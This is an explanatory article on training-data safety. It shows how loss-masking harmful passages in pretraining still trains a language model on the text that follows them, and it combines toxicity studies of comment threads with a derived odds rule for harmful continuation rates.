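# How training on the text after masked harmful passages can teach a model to continue them

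## What does masking a harmful passage remove from training?

Loss masking trains a language model on a text without training it to produce every part of that text. Researchers have applied it to insults and other toxic passages. A masked passage stays in the training data as input, but the model isn't trained to produce it. The model is still trained to produce the text that follows. On a web forum, that text is often toxic too, so the model may learn to continue harmful text that is already in its input, even if it never learned from those documents how to start it.

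### Next-token loss and the loss mask

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model goes through an enormous body of text (15 trillion tokens for the open models described in *Apertus* (2025)) and at every position gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a document of $T$ tokens, training lowers the sum

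$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before $x_i$. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. An optimiser computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This usually makes the text the model has just processed slightly more probable, including any insults in it.

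A loss mask puts a weight $m_i$ on each term, 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for tokens it should not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} m_i\,\ell_i.$$

In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, masking takes one setting, ignore_index, which names a target value that adds nothing to the gradient. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, trace the method to Llama 2, a 2023 model whose developers wanted it to answer questions without learning to write them. To test masking, they trained a small GPT-2 model further on company emails, 100 of which carried an invented signature. Given a sign-off and the name, the model trained without a mask completed the signature every time, and it produced the signature in 47% of samples even from a blank prompt. When the signature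 was masked in training, the model never produced it in either case. The test covered only one small model and one fixed string, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

Large training runs use loss masks for reasons unrelated to harm. Training for the *Apertus* models skipped the loss on 2% of tokens to keep the models from reproducing their training data word for word. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mask on long repetitive sequences, which had been destabilizing training.

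The model reads tokens covered by a loss mask just as it reads the rest. Loss masking is easy to confuse with two other techniques that hide tokens from the model. One is an attention mask, which *Apertus* uses alongside its loss mask to stop the model from reading across the boundary between unrelated documents. The other is the masking in BERT, an older kind of language model, which blanks out words for the model to fill in.

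### Why keep the passage at all?

The obvious alternative to masking a harmful passage is to delete it. Developers commonly filter toxic documents out of pretraining data, but this makes models worse at recognising toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between zero and a quarter of the data. As that share rose, the models got better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones, but they also wrote more toxic text. A model that moderates comments or has to answer an abusive user sensibly needs to recognise toxic text, and a developer would like it to do so without writing more of it.

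The case for masking harmful text rather than deleting it is strongest for insults, harassment and similar text, and much weaker for text whose harm lies in the knowledge it conveys, such as laboratory protocols. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that deleting text related to biological threats gave durable protection, while deleting toxic text has not done the same against toxicity. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, and may need some understanding of bad behaviour to resist it.

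Deleting whole documents also wastes harmless text, since a harmful sentence often sits in an otherwise ordinary page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that for the same loss of medical ability, the model kept more of its ability in biology when they filtered tokens than when they filtered documents. They tested both loss masking and token removal, which replaces each flagged token with a placeholder so that the model neither predicts it nor reads it. Masking leaves later sentences with a coherent context, but Rathi and Radford point out that it may also let the model build up usable representations of the masked material. They want to prevent this, whereas the method that most directly concerns harmful text depends on it.

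### The SLUNG objective

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their method SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A span classifier, which is a separate and much smaller model, scores stretches of text for harm. From its scores each token gets a label $l_i$, equal to 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. Training then minimises

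$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]}\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\,f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens the developer chooses $f$, and Wang and colleagues try two choices:

$$f_\theta = 0 \;\;\text{(masked)}, \qquad f_\theta = \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big) \;\;\text{(unlikelihood)}.$$

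The first is the loss mask again, with $m_i = 1 - l_i$. The second, an unlikelihood loss, penalises the model for giving a flagged token high probability. Because the minus sign stands in front of the whole sum, the unlikelihood variant adds $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability of the token that actually occurs. This term is positive and grows as the model assigns the flagged token a higher probability. The table below compares the treatments. Its last column gives the push that one training step exerts on the token's score, the raw number from which the model computes the probability.

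| Treatment | Term added to the loss | Value at p = 0.9 | Value at p = 0.01 | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −log p | 0.11 | 4.61 | up, in proportion to 1 − p |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Unlikelihood loss | −log(1 − p) | 2.30 | 0.01 | down, in proportion to p |

A loss mask does not teach the model to avoid the passage, and the rest of training determines how probable those words are. The unlikelihood loss trains the model to make them less probable, so mistakes by the classifier do more harm. Wang and colleagues therefore applied it only to sentences that their classifier scored above 0.99 for toxicity, while they masked everything above 0.0001.

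Both variants still train the model on the text after a flagged passage, which matters more for this question than how they differ. A masked span is a run of flagged tokens that the loss leaves out, and follow-on text is the unmasked tokens after it in the same document. Follow-on text has label 0, so it gets the ordinary loss, and the model predicts it with the masked span in context. Wang and colleagues rely on this, because a model has to interpret a remark to predict the reply well. Their masked models recognised toxic text better, without the rise in toxic output that ordinary training on it caused. The models could also state facts about invented authors whose names they seldom wrote.

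### Two roles for one token

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, supply the vocabulary for what is going on. Every token enters training twice. In its target role it is the thing to predict. In its context role it is part of what the model reads when it predicts later tokens. They make the split explicit by imagining two copies of the document: $c$, which the model reads, and $y$, which supplies the tokens to predict. Each term of the loss then becomes

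$$\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i}).$$

In ordinary training the two copies are identical. A loss mask strikes tokens out of $y$ and leaves $c$ alone.

*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) also separates a token's role as a label from its role as context, and applies this distinction to the gradient. Part of the training signal from a token $x_t$ comes from its own loss $\ell_t$. The rest comes from the losses $\ell_k$ of later tokens, whose gradients reach $x_t$ because the model used it as context to predict them. Masking $x_t$ removes the first part but leaves the second, except where the later tokens are masked too.

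### A forum exchange, token by token

Take an invented thread of three posts. The first asks "Is my chain worn?", the second answers "You clown." and a third poster joins in with "Clowns should walk." Suppose that each word and punctuation mark is one token, and that the span classifier flags the second post but lets the third one through, which addresses nobody and contains no very bad word. (The very first token, "Is", can be left aside.)

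| Position | Token just read | Token to predict | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is | my | ordinary |
| 2 | my | chain | ordinary |
| 3 | chain | worn | ordinary |
| 4 | worn | ? | ordinary |
| 5 | ? | You | none |
| 6 | You | clown | none |
| 7 | clown | . | none |
| 8 | . | Clowns | ordinary |
| 9 | Clowns | should | ordinary |
| 10 | should | walk | ordinary |
| 11 | walk | . | ordinary |

At position 5, the model has read a polite question about a bicycle, and the thread continues with an insult. The mask prevents training at this position from teaching the model to answer such a question rudely. It also prevents training at positions 6 and 7 from teaching the model to finish the insult.

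The rows without a loss are not quite the rows in which the model reads the insult. The insult occupies positions 6 to 8, while the missing losses belong to positions 5 to 7, because a mask goes by the token to predict and not by the token just read. (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses the same arrangement for a different purpose. It drops the loss wherever the next token is a special quarantine marker, so that the model learns to condition on the marker without learning to write it.) The offset matters at position 8. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a hidden state at each position, a long list of numbers that it refines layer by layer. As Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, set out, the model reads its prediction for token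 $i+1$ off the final hidden state at position $i$. The prediction of "Clowns" therefore comes off the hidden state of the full stop after "You clown", which is itself a masked token. Its term in the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{Clowns} \mid \text{Is my chain worn? You clown.}),$$

and training lowers it at full strength. In other words, at the last token of the insult the model gets direct practice in joining in.

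The other masked tokens do not drop out of learning either. To predict "Clowns", the model at position 8 uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on the hidden states of earlier positions, and "clown" at position 7 is an obvious place to look. Gradients travel back along the same route. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, derive the general rule by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters. With the mask added and the indices matched to the formulas above, it becomes

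$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{k>i} m_k \,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_k.$$

The weight $m_k$ applies to the token being predicted, not to the position $i$ where the computation happens. For "clown", $i = 7$. The mask removes the term for the full stop that follows, $k = 8$, but leaves four terms, one for each token of the third post. The same four remain for "You". Only the last layer at positions 6 and 7 gets no signal, because its output there is used only to predict the next token. Every layer below it is trained to represent the insult in whatever way best helps predict the reply.

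Wang and colleagues describe this path when they write that, with the loss masked, the hidden state of a high-risk token is optimised only to help generate low-risk tokens. That is true of gradients that pass through the hidden state. But a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training on low-risk tokens also changes the parameters it uses to generate high-risk ones. Rofin and colleagues count this sharing as a separate channel of learning. In the example, training the model to output the word "Clowns" in the third post changes parameters it also uses to choose its first reply to a polite question.

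It is less clear how much the backward path contributes in practice. Wu and colleagues trained transformers with the path blocked. On an artificial task built to need preparation at earlier positions, the error was 0.97 with the path blocked and 0.016 with it open. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26. On ordinary language, blocking the path made little difference to models of GPT-2's size and more to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. None of these runs included masked spans. But what the model learns at position 8 does not depend on the backward path. Even with the path blocked, attention would carry information about the insult forward, and the loss on "Clowns" would train the model to use that information.

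The mask withholds training on producing the harmful passage. It does not withhold training on what to write after it.

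## Why does text after a masked passage often carry the harm on?

What a model learns from the text after a masked passage depends on what people tend to write after something harmful. Suppose a blog post opens with "To fake a resident's parking permit, scan a neighbour's". The mask covers that sentence but not the rest of the post or the comments under it.

### What can come next

The sentence after a masked passage might be "Carve the council's stamp out of a potato." It plainly continues the harmful passage, but a classifier can miss it, perhaps because carving a potato sounds harmless. The model then gets practice in writing harmful text after harmful text.

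The text may also continue the theme in words that would be harmless if read alone. A commenter agrees ("Good tip, my whole street should do this"), the author gives the next step ("Laminate it and round off the corners"), or somebody reports success ("Three weeks now and no ticket"). In context, each of these endorses or extends the fraud, and a model trained to predict them there learns to do the same.

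A rebuttal or correction, such as "Your neighbour will get the fine, so don't", trains the model to object to the harmful text it has just read instead of continuing it. A change of subject ("Does anyone know when the pool reopens?") trains it to drop the matter, which also discourages elaboration but is less useful.

All of these compete, because the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens add up to one. Every rebuttal in the training text makes agreement a little less probable in similar places, and vice versa. With enough data, the model's continuations of a masked span should come to resemble the mix of unmasked text it has seen there, so it matters how common each kind is. The closest measurements come from studies of online comment threads. Most count toxic replies, and a few also record whether a reply agrees.

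### How often a toxic comment draws a toxic reply

Most comments are civil, even on rough sites. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024), Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues scored about 500 million comments from eight platforms with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. In most of their datasets, fewer than 10% of comments counted as toxic.

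Three other studies compare replies to toxic comments with replies to civil ones. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, also used Perspective, on 1.18 million conversations involving news outlets or candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. Shankaran and Sharma (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, applied a different automatic classifier to 1.1 million comments from eight Reddit communities that tolerate profanity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed an archive of 1.25 million human-labelled comments under news articles. Crowd workers had judged each comment without seeing the one it answered.

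| Study | Setting | Toxic replies after a toxic comment | Toxic replies after a non-toxic comment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saveski and colleagues | Twitter, news outlets | 30% | 18% | 1.65 |
| Saveski and colleagues | Twitter, election candidates | 27% | 16% | 1.64 |
| Shankaran and Sharma | Reddit | 27.9% | 19.3% | 1.45 |
| Yue and Vance | News comments | about 16% | about 7% | 2.39 |

Yue and Vance give only the ratio for the news comments. The two percentages follow from that ratio and the overall toxic share of 7.6%, assuming comments that draw replies are toxic about as often as the rest.

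All the ratios point the same way, but their sizes are hard to compare because they depend on the labels. Yue and Vance found that random labelling errors weaken the measured link between comment and reply. When they used one human rater per comment instead of all of them, their ratio fell from 2.39 to 1.63. The measured link is also weaker when a labeller flags many comments, and the Reddit classifier flagged 17% of comments. Labels can also raise the ratio. Detoxify, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave 3.44 on the same news comments at a common setting.

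A toxic reply is not necessarily a reaction to the comment above it, since some articles attract abuse from the first comment to the last. On a logarithmic scale, differences between articles account for 36% of the link that Yue and Vance measured. This matters less for a language model, which learns whatever association helps it predict the next token, than for a moderator wondering whether deleting one comment would calm a thread. But to the extent that the topic explains the abuse, the model may learn to respond to the topic instead of the insult.

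The association also fades quickly. When Shankaran and Sharma predicted a comment's toxicity score from the scores of the five comments above it, the nearest two had weights of about 0.11 and 0.10, and the other three had weights between 0.02 and 0.05. Over whole threads, Avalle and colleagues found average toxicity roughly level from beginning to end, although longer threads were more toxic overall. The extra risk therefore sits mostly in the text soon after a masked span. (Even this is approximate for training data, since laying a branching thread out as one document can put comments side by side that don't answer each other.)

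Toxicity can recur even in a short stretch of text. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, 53% of 202 toxic conversations contained more than one toxic comment, according to *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025). The median conversation had only three comments after the first toxic one, and moderators had locked most of the threads. But toxicity declines in some conversations. Yue and Vance studied collections from Reddit and from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and found that the share of hate speech fell by two to two and a half percentage points with each level of reply. Other researchers had gathered these collections by searching for hateful keywords, which may well catch conversations at their most hateful point, when the replies that follow are likely to be milder.

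In every row of the table, at least 70% of the replies to toxic comments are not toxic. If rude replies to rude comments were the only danger, training on the text after masked passages would mostly teach the model not to reply in kind.

### Agreement and rebuttal

Many of those civil-sounding replies agree with the toxic comment. In *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers label 2,000 Reddit threads for offensive language and for whether each comment agreed with the ones before it. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply, so those who do reply disproportionately approve of it.

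The annotators, who could see the thread, judged 91% of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive themselves. A classifier that looks for bad language would have had less evidence, because about a third of all offensive replies by Reddit users contained nothing from a list of 378 profane words, phrases and patterns.

Open disagreement seems to be much rarer on Reddit. For a separate set of 500 offensive threads, Baheti and colleagues used an automatic classifier on the users' replies, which labelled 21% as agreeing, 75% as neutral and about 4% as disagreeing. The classifier was poor at recognising agreement or disagreement, so the exact shares are unreliable. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2024) found similarly little opposition in communities devoted to hate. In 336 hand-labelled pairs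 of a newcomer's comment and a reply to it, about 7% had counter-speech, meaning speech that opposes hate speech.

*Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter* (2018) found a very different figure, with counter-speech making up 75% of 1,711 replies to 558 hateful tweets. The researchers collected those tweets to study counter-speech, so the figure is not a base rate for replies to hateful tweets in general. It does suggest that most replies can be rebuttals in some places online, and that what a model learns from follow-on text will depend on which sites its developers collected.

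Rebuttals are also especially at risk of being masked, because many are rude. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored the counter-speech that Hickey and colleagues collected as 88% more toxic, on average, than replies in the same communities that were neither hate speech nor counter-speech. Removing quotations and replacing slurs barely changed this. Such a classifier is therefore more likely to mask "Shut up, you bigot" than a calm "Agreed". To that extent, masking shifts the remaining training examples away from objecting and towards going along. It is unclear how large this shift is in practice. Hate speech scored higher still, so a mask would remove open hate more readily than rebuttals.

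### Why classifiers pass follow-on text

In the SLUNG experiments, Wang and colleagues took 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Even under the strict threshold of their masked variant, 97 million of these tokens, or 46%, kept the ordinary loss. Under the looser threshold of the unlikelihood variant, 84% did. Much of this text must be harmless, and some of it comes before the toxic sentence. But the classifier scored each sentence separately, so it could not distinguish "Good tip" under a soup recipe from "Good tip" under the permit trick.

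People judge a reply differently when they can see what it answers. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), annotators who saw the comment above judged 19% of the replies that had looked like counter-speech in isolation to be hateful. Far more often, though, context makes a reply look less harmful. The same annotators moved 34% of apparently hateful replies to neutral. Yue and Vance report a sharper drop for a subset of the news comments, where raters who saw the preceding comment called 1.2% of replies toxic, against 7.2% for the original raters. So a classifier that ignores context will miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones, and only the misses leave harmful text in the loss.

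Giving a classifier the whole thread doesn't solve the problem either. The best offensive-language classifier that Baheti and colleagues trained had access to the full thread, but its F1 score was only 0.74 on opening posts and 0.70 on replies. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged text that is harmful) with recall (the share of harmful text that is flagged).

Large language models apparently miss more toxic replies when the preceding comment is also toxic, and text after a masked harmful passage is in the same position as those replies. When Yue and Vance showed Claude Haiku 5.5 the preceding comment, it flagged 69% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of the toxic replies to civil ones. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 17% and 27%. When Haiku read the replies alone, it did not flag fewer of the ones written in response to toxic comments.

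Some harm is also hard to spot from the wording. Shankaran and Sharma mention a crude pun on a singer's name that Perspective scored at 0.02 and their own classifier at 0.98. Filtering by phrase can miss such harm too. DialoGPT is a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, after its developers removed threads that contained offensive phrases. When Baheti and colleagues tested it, only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, but it was still almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The developers filtered whole threads rather than masking the loss, but a mask that relied on the same phrases would also miss agreement that was politely worded.

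Finally, a classifier can find a harmful passage but misjudge where it ends. If it flags only "fake" and "permit" in the opening line of the blog post, the mask leaves "scan a neighbour's" in the loss, and the model learns to finish the sentence.

### A medical classifier at close range

Rathi and Radford dealt with the boundary problem directly, using a classifier to find medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, one token at a time. They describe the classifier in enough detail to show where the difficulties are.

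To get labelled tokens to train it on, they first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude models describe its features and identify the medical ones. Dropping those with unreliable descriptions left 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 responded to it at four standard deviations or more above their average. They then gave the same label to any token next to a medical one if at least one feature responded to it at all, and repeated this step until nothing changed. The step is meant to include words like "insert" and "the" in "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is obviously medical.

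Running a sparse autoencoder over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It has 224 million parameters and combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of "virus" to classify it as a medical or a computing term. On held-out web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model.

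An F1 of 0.894 is a good score for a hard task, but it doesn't show how much medical text got through. Recall could be anywhere from 81% to 100%, depending on the precision. The classifier also disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. It may have been right in some of those cases, since the labels were noisy and Rathi and Radford hoped the classifier would learn to be more accurate than the labels.

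To see how much such errors matter, they randomly flipped the classifier's labels at various rates and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. They measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as well as one trained on filtered text. The first small increases in error removed much of this effect, and further increases made less difference.

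This steepness may not carry over to toxic follow-on text. The experiment measured medical ability, and a few leaked sentences may be enough to teach a medical fact, whereas a habit of joining in with insults might need many examples. Random flips also spread mistakes evenly through the corpus, masking harmless tokens and exposing medical ones. The misses described above would more often expose a whole sentence directly after a masked one, which gives the model a coherent example of how to continue. Rathi and Radford found that a lower threshold can make up for a weak classifier, though it also removes more harmless text.

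### Instructions are a different problem from insults

The thread studies provide little evidence about dangerous instructions, but there are good reasons to expect harm to continue more often there. Most people who read an insult don't reply with another. Someone writing instructions, however, has already decided to go on, and each step usually leads to another on the same subject and with the same purpose. Few manuals include arguments against following them. The chance that one harmful step leads to another should therefore be far above the 16% to 30% in the table. This is an inference from how instructions are written, since none of these studies counted them.

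Harmful instructions can also be harder to detect than insults. An insult's harm is usually in its wording, so even a crude classifier will catch many of them. The harm in a procedure may lie in a purpose that the author states only once, at the start. A guide to faking a permit might include steps such as "Match the weight of the paper" and "Laminate it and round off the corners", which could also appear in a craft magazine. If the classifier flags only the sentence about faking the permit, the ordinary loss still applies to the steps and trains the model to follow a dishonest aim with the next practical step.

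A laboratory protocol is full of technical terms, so the spreading step that Rathi and Radford used would also mask many of the ordinary words between them. It would help much less with instructions in household language. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that builds medical ability, so it could miss an influential passage. They consider dual-use information, which has both harmless and harmful uses, especially hard for this kind of filter. The classifier may label every sentence of such material correctly by subject and still miss what the author wants the reader to do with it.

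## How much harmful continuation can get past a mask?

A mask that catches nine in ten harmful sentences cuts the start rate, the probability that a model produces harmful text when its context is harmless, to about a tenth. The continuation rate, the same probability when the context already contains harmful text, can fall by much less. The difference follows from the loss function, and we can calculate it from how often the span classifier errs on follow-on text.

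### What masked training aims at

Suppose that in the training text the token $x$ follows the context $c$ with probability $p(x \mid c)$, and that the mask covers it with probability $m(c,x)$. (A classifier that scores whole sentences also looks at words after $x$, in which case $m$ is an average over the ways the sentence can end.) If the model gives $x$ the probability $q(x \mid c)$, its expected loss in this context is

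$$-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\bigl(1-m(c,x)\bigr)\,\log q(x \mid c).$$

The model's probabilities have to add up to one, and under that constraint the sum is smallest when they are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithm:

$$q(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,\bigl(1-m(c,x)\bigr)}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid c)\,\bigl(1-m(c,x')\bigr).$$

$Z(c)$ is the share of next tokens after $c$ that the mask leaves in the loss. To find the best-fitting model's predictions after $c$, one would collect every occurrence of $c$ in the corpus, discard those where the mask covers the next token, and count the next tokens in the rest. The mask doesn't change the context $c$, which may consist entirely of masked text.

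Span classifiers usually flag whole sentences, so it would be handy to have the same formula for sentences. The missing step comes from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, a method for steering a finished language model towards an attribute $a$, such as formality. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{\le i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

and multiplying over all the tokens gives the probability of the whole text given the attribute. Now let $a$ stand for "the mask keeps this sentence". The chance that $x_i$ stays in the loss, given the text up to and including it, is $P(a \mid x_{\le i})$, so the right-hand side is exactly what masked training aims at for each token. When we multiply over the sentence, the intermediate factors cancel, and for a sentence $s$ that the mask covers with probability $M(c,s)$ we get

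$$q(s \mid c) = \frac{p(s \mid c)\,\bigl(1-M(c,s)\bigr)}{Z(c)},$$

with $Z(c)$ now the share of next sentences that the mask keeps. Yang and Klein need a second model at generation time to supply the factor for $a$, whereas masked training builds it into the parameters.

The cancellation works only if the mask covers each sentence entirely or not at all. Counting a partly flagged sentence as caught would overstate the protection.

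### The odds rule

Sort the sentences that can follow $c$ into harmful and harmless, and let $h$ be the harmful share in the training text. The classifier catches a share $r$ of the harmful ones (its recall) and wrongly masks a share $f$ of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). What stays in the loss is $h(1-r)$ of harmful text and $(1-h)(1-f)$ of harmless text. Dividing one by the other gets rid of $Z(c)$:

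$$\frac{q(\text{harmful} \mid c)}{q(\text{harmless} \mid c)} = \frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

The left-hand side is the odds of harmful text, which is its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Masking multiplies the odds by $(1-r)/(1-f)$.

This rule is a calculation rather than a published finding about language models, but its core is well known in statistics. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, consider a model that predicts a yes or a no and is trained on a subsample that keeps yes cases with probability $a(1)$ and no cases with probability $a(0)$. The subsample shifts the log odds by $\log\bigl(a(1)/a(0)\bigr)$. Here $a(1)$ is $1-r$ and $a(0)$ is $1-f$. The identity still holds if these probabilities vary with the inputs, so $r$ and $f$ have to be the classifier's rates in the context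 at hand. For the sentence after a masked one, $r$ is the classifier's recall on harmful sentences in that position, not its recall on toxic comments in general.

The rule assumes enough data to learn the rates in each context and a model flexible enough to represent them separately. Fithian and Hastie show what can go wrong otherwise with an invented example in which oatmeal protects most people from a rare disease but endangers those with a family history of it. When a model too simple to represent this interaction is fitted to the full population, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When the same model is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than half. The estimated effect reversed even though the sampling shifted the true log-odds by the same amount for everyone.

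A large language model is far more flexible than that, but it uses the same parameters in every context, so what it learns from quiet threads can affect what it does after an insult. It may also finish training well short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues trained an existing model on only 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of which came from the toxic Reddit documents, so the model kept much of its earlier behaviour. The odds rule gives the point towards which masked training pushes a model, but how close a real model gets has to be measured by experiment.

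### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus, the next sentence is harmful with probability 0.01 after a harmless sentence and 0.8 after a harmful one. Both numbers are invented, but the second is meant to be closer to the rate in written instructions than to the rate for insults in the thread studies.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 sentences that follow a harmless one are harmful. A classifier with recall 0.9 and no false positives masks nine of them, which leaves one harmful sentence among the 991 that are unmasked. The rate at which harmful text starts after a harmless sentence drops tenfold, from 0.01 to about 0.001.

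Out of 1,000 sentences that follow a harmful one, 800 are harmful, and the same classifier masks 720 of these. That leaves 80 harmful sentences and 200 harmless ones, so the continuation rate is 80/280, or 0.29. Both odds have fallen tenfold. A small probability is nearly equal to its odds, so it also falls about tenfold, but a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, and reducing those to 0.4 lowers the probability only to 0.29.

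The table shows how the continuation rate changes when the classifier does better or worse on follow-on text. If whether a sentence is harmful depends only on the sentence before it, a continuation rate of $k$ produces harmful runs that average $1/(1-k)$ sentences, counting the first.

| Recall on follow-on text | Harmless follow-on text also masked | Continuation rate | Mean run, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
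| no mask | none | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | none | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | half | 0.44 | 1.8 |

The mask looks more effective when measured by how much harmful text the model adds. If a user supplies the first harmful sentence, the model adds $k/(1-k)$ more on average, which is again the odds of continuing. At recall 0.9 this average falls tenfold, from 4 to 0.4, even though the model still continues more than a quarter of the time. Which figure matters more depends on the harm. The chance of continuing matters more for instructions, where one further step may be all that a reader was missing, than for insults, where one more adds little.

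The row for recall 0.5 is probably more realistic for many classifiers, because follow-on text is much harder to judge than the passage before it. A developer who measured recall on openings would expect 0.29 but get 0.67.

The continuation rate rises fastest when the mask misses little harmful text. As the missed share grows from 1% to 10%, the rate climbs from 0.04 to 0.29, but it only moves from 0.67 to 0.70 as the share grows from 50% to 59%. Rathi and Radford saw a curve with a similar shape for medical ability when they flipped labels at random.

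Masking also becomes less effective as harmful text becomes more likely to lead to more harm. At recall 0.9, it lowers a continuation probability of 0.3 to 0.04, but lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.91.

### Why masking harmless replies makes things worse

In the last row of the table, the classifier still catches nine in ten harmful sentences, but it also masks half of the harmless ones. The continuation rate rises from 0.29 to 0.44, even though no additional harmful text enters the loss, because the model now trains on only half as many of the harmless replies that teach it to stop.

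A classifier that masks harmful and harmless follow-on text at equal rates doesn't change the odds of a harmful continuation, and one that masks harmless text at a higher rate raises them. The same rule applies to any two kinds of continuation, including rude rebuttals and polite agreement. If a toxicity classifier masks 40% of the rebuttals to a bigoted comment and 10% of the agreement, the odds that the model agrees rather than objects are 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times what they would be without a mask.

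A developer may still want to accept some false positives. Lowering the classifier's threshold raises both $r$ and $f$, but it reduces the continuation rate as long as the missed share of harmful text shrinks by a larger factor than the kept share of harmless text. Going from recall 0.9 with no false positives to recall 0.99 with half the harmless text masked would bring the continuation rate in the example down from 0.29 to 0.07. Rathi and Radford similarly attribute the success of their aggressive filters, which masked up to half of all tokens, to removing proportionally more of the unwanted text than of the rest. They also found that these filters made the models worse across the board.

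### The harm a classifier misses becomes more common

So far the calculation has assumed that misses are random. But a classifier that scores each sentence separately, like the one Wang and colleagues used, makes the same decision about a sentence wherever it appears. Recall of 0.9 then means that nine-tenths of the harmful text is always masked and the rest never is.

For a sentence that the classifier never flags, $M(c,s)$ is zero and the formula reduces to $p(s \mid c)/Z(c)$. In the example, $Z(c)$ after a harmful sentence is 0.28, because the mask keeps 280 of every 1,000 follow-on sentences. Dividing by 0.28 multiplies the probability by 3.6. If "Laminate it and round off the corners" followed the opening of the permit trick with probability 0.05 in the training text, its target probability under masked training would be 0.18. The total probability of undetected harmful continuations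 rises from 0.08 to 0.29.

Masking therefore reduces harmful continuation overall but increases the kind that its classifier cannot detect. The effect is negligible after a harmless sentence, because the mask keeps more than 99% of the text there.

At the optimum, the only harmful sentences the model writes are ones missed by the classifier that built the mask. Testing the finished model with that same classifier would therefore find no harm, even though the true continuation rate would be 0.29.

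### Perfect masks and empty ones

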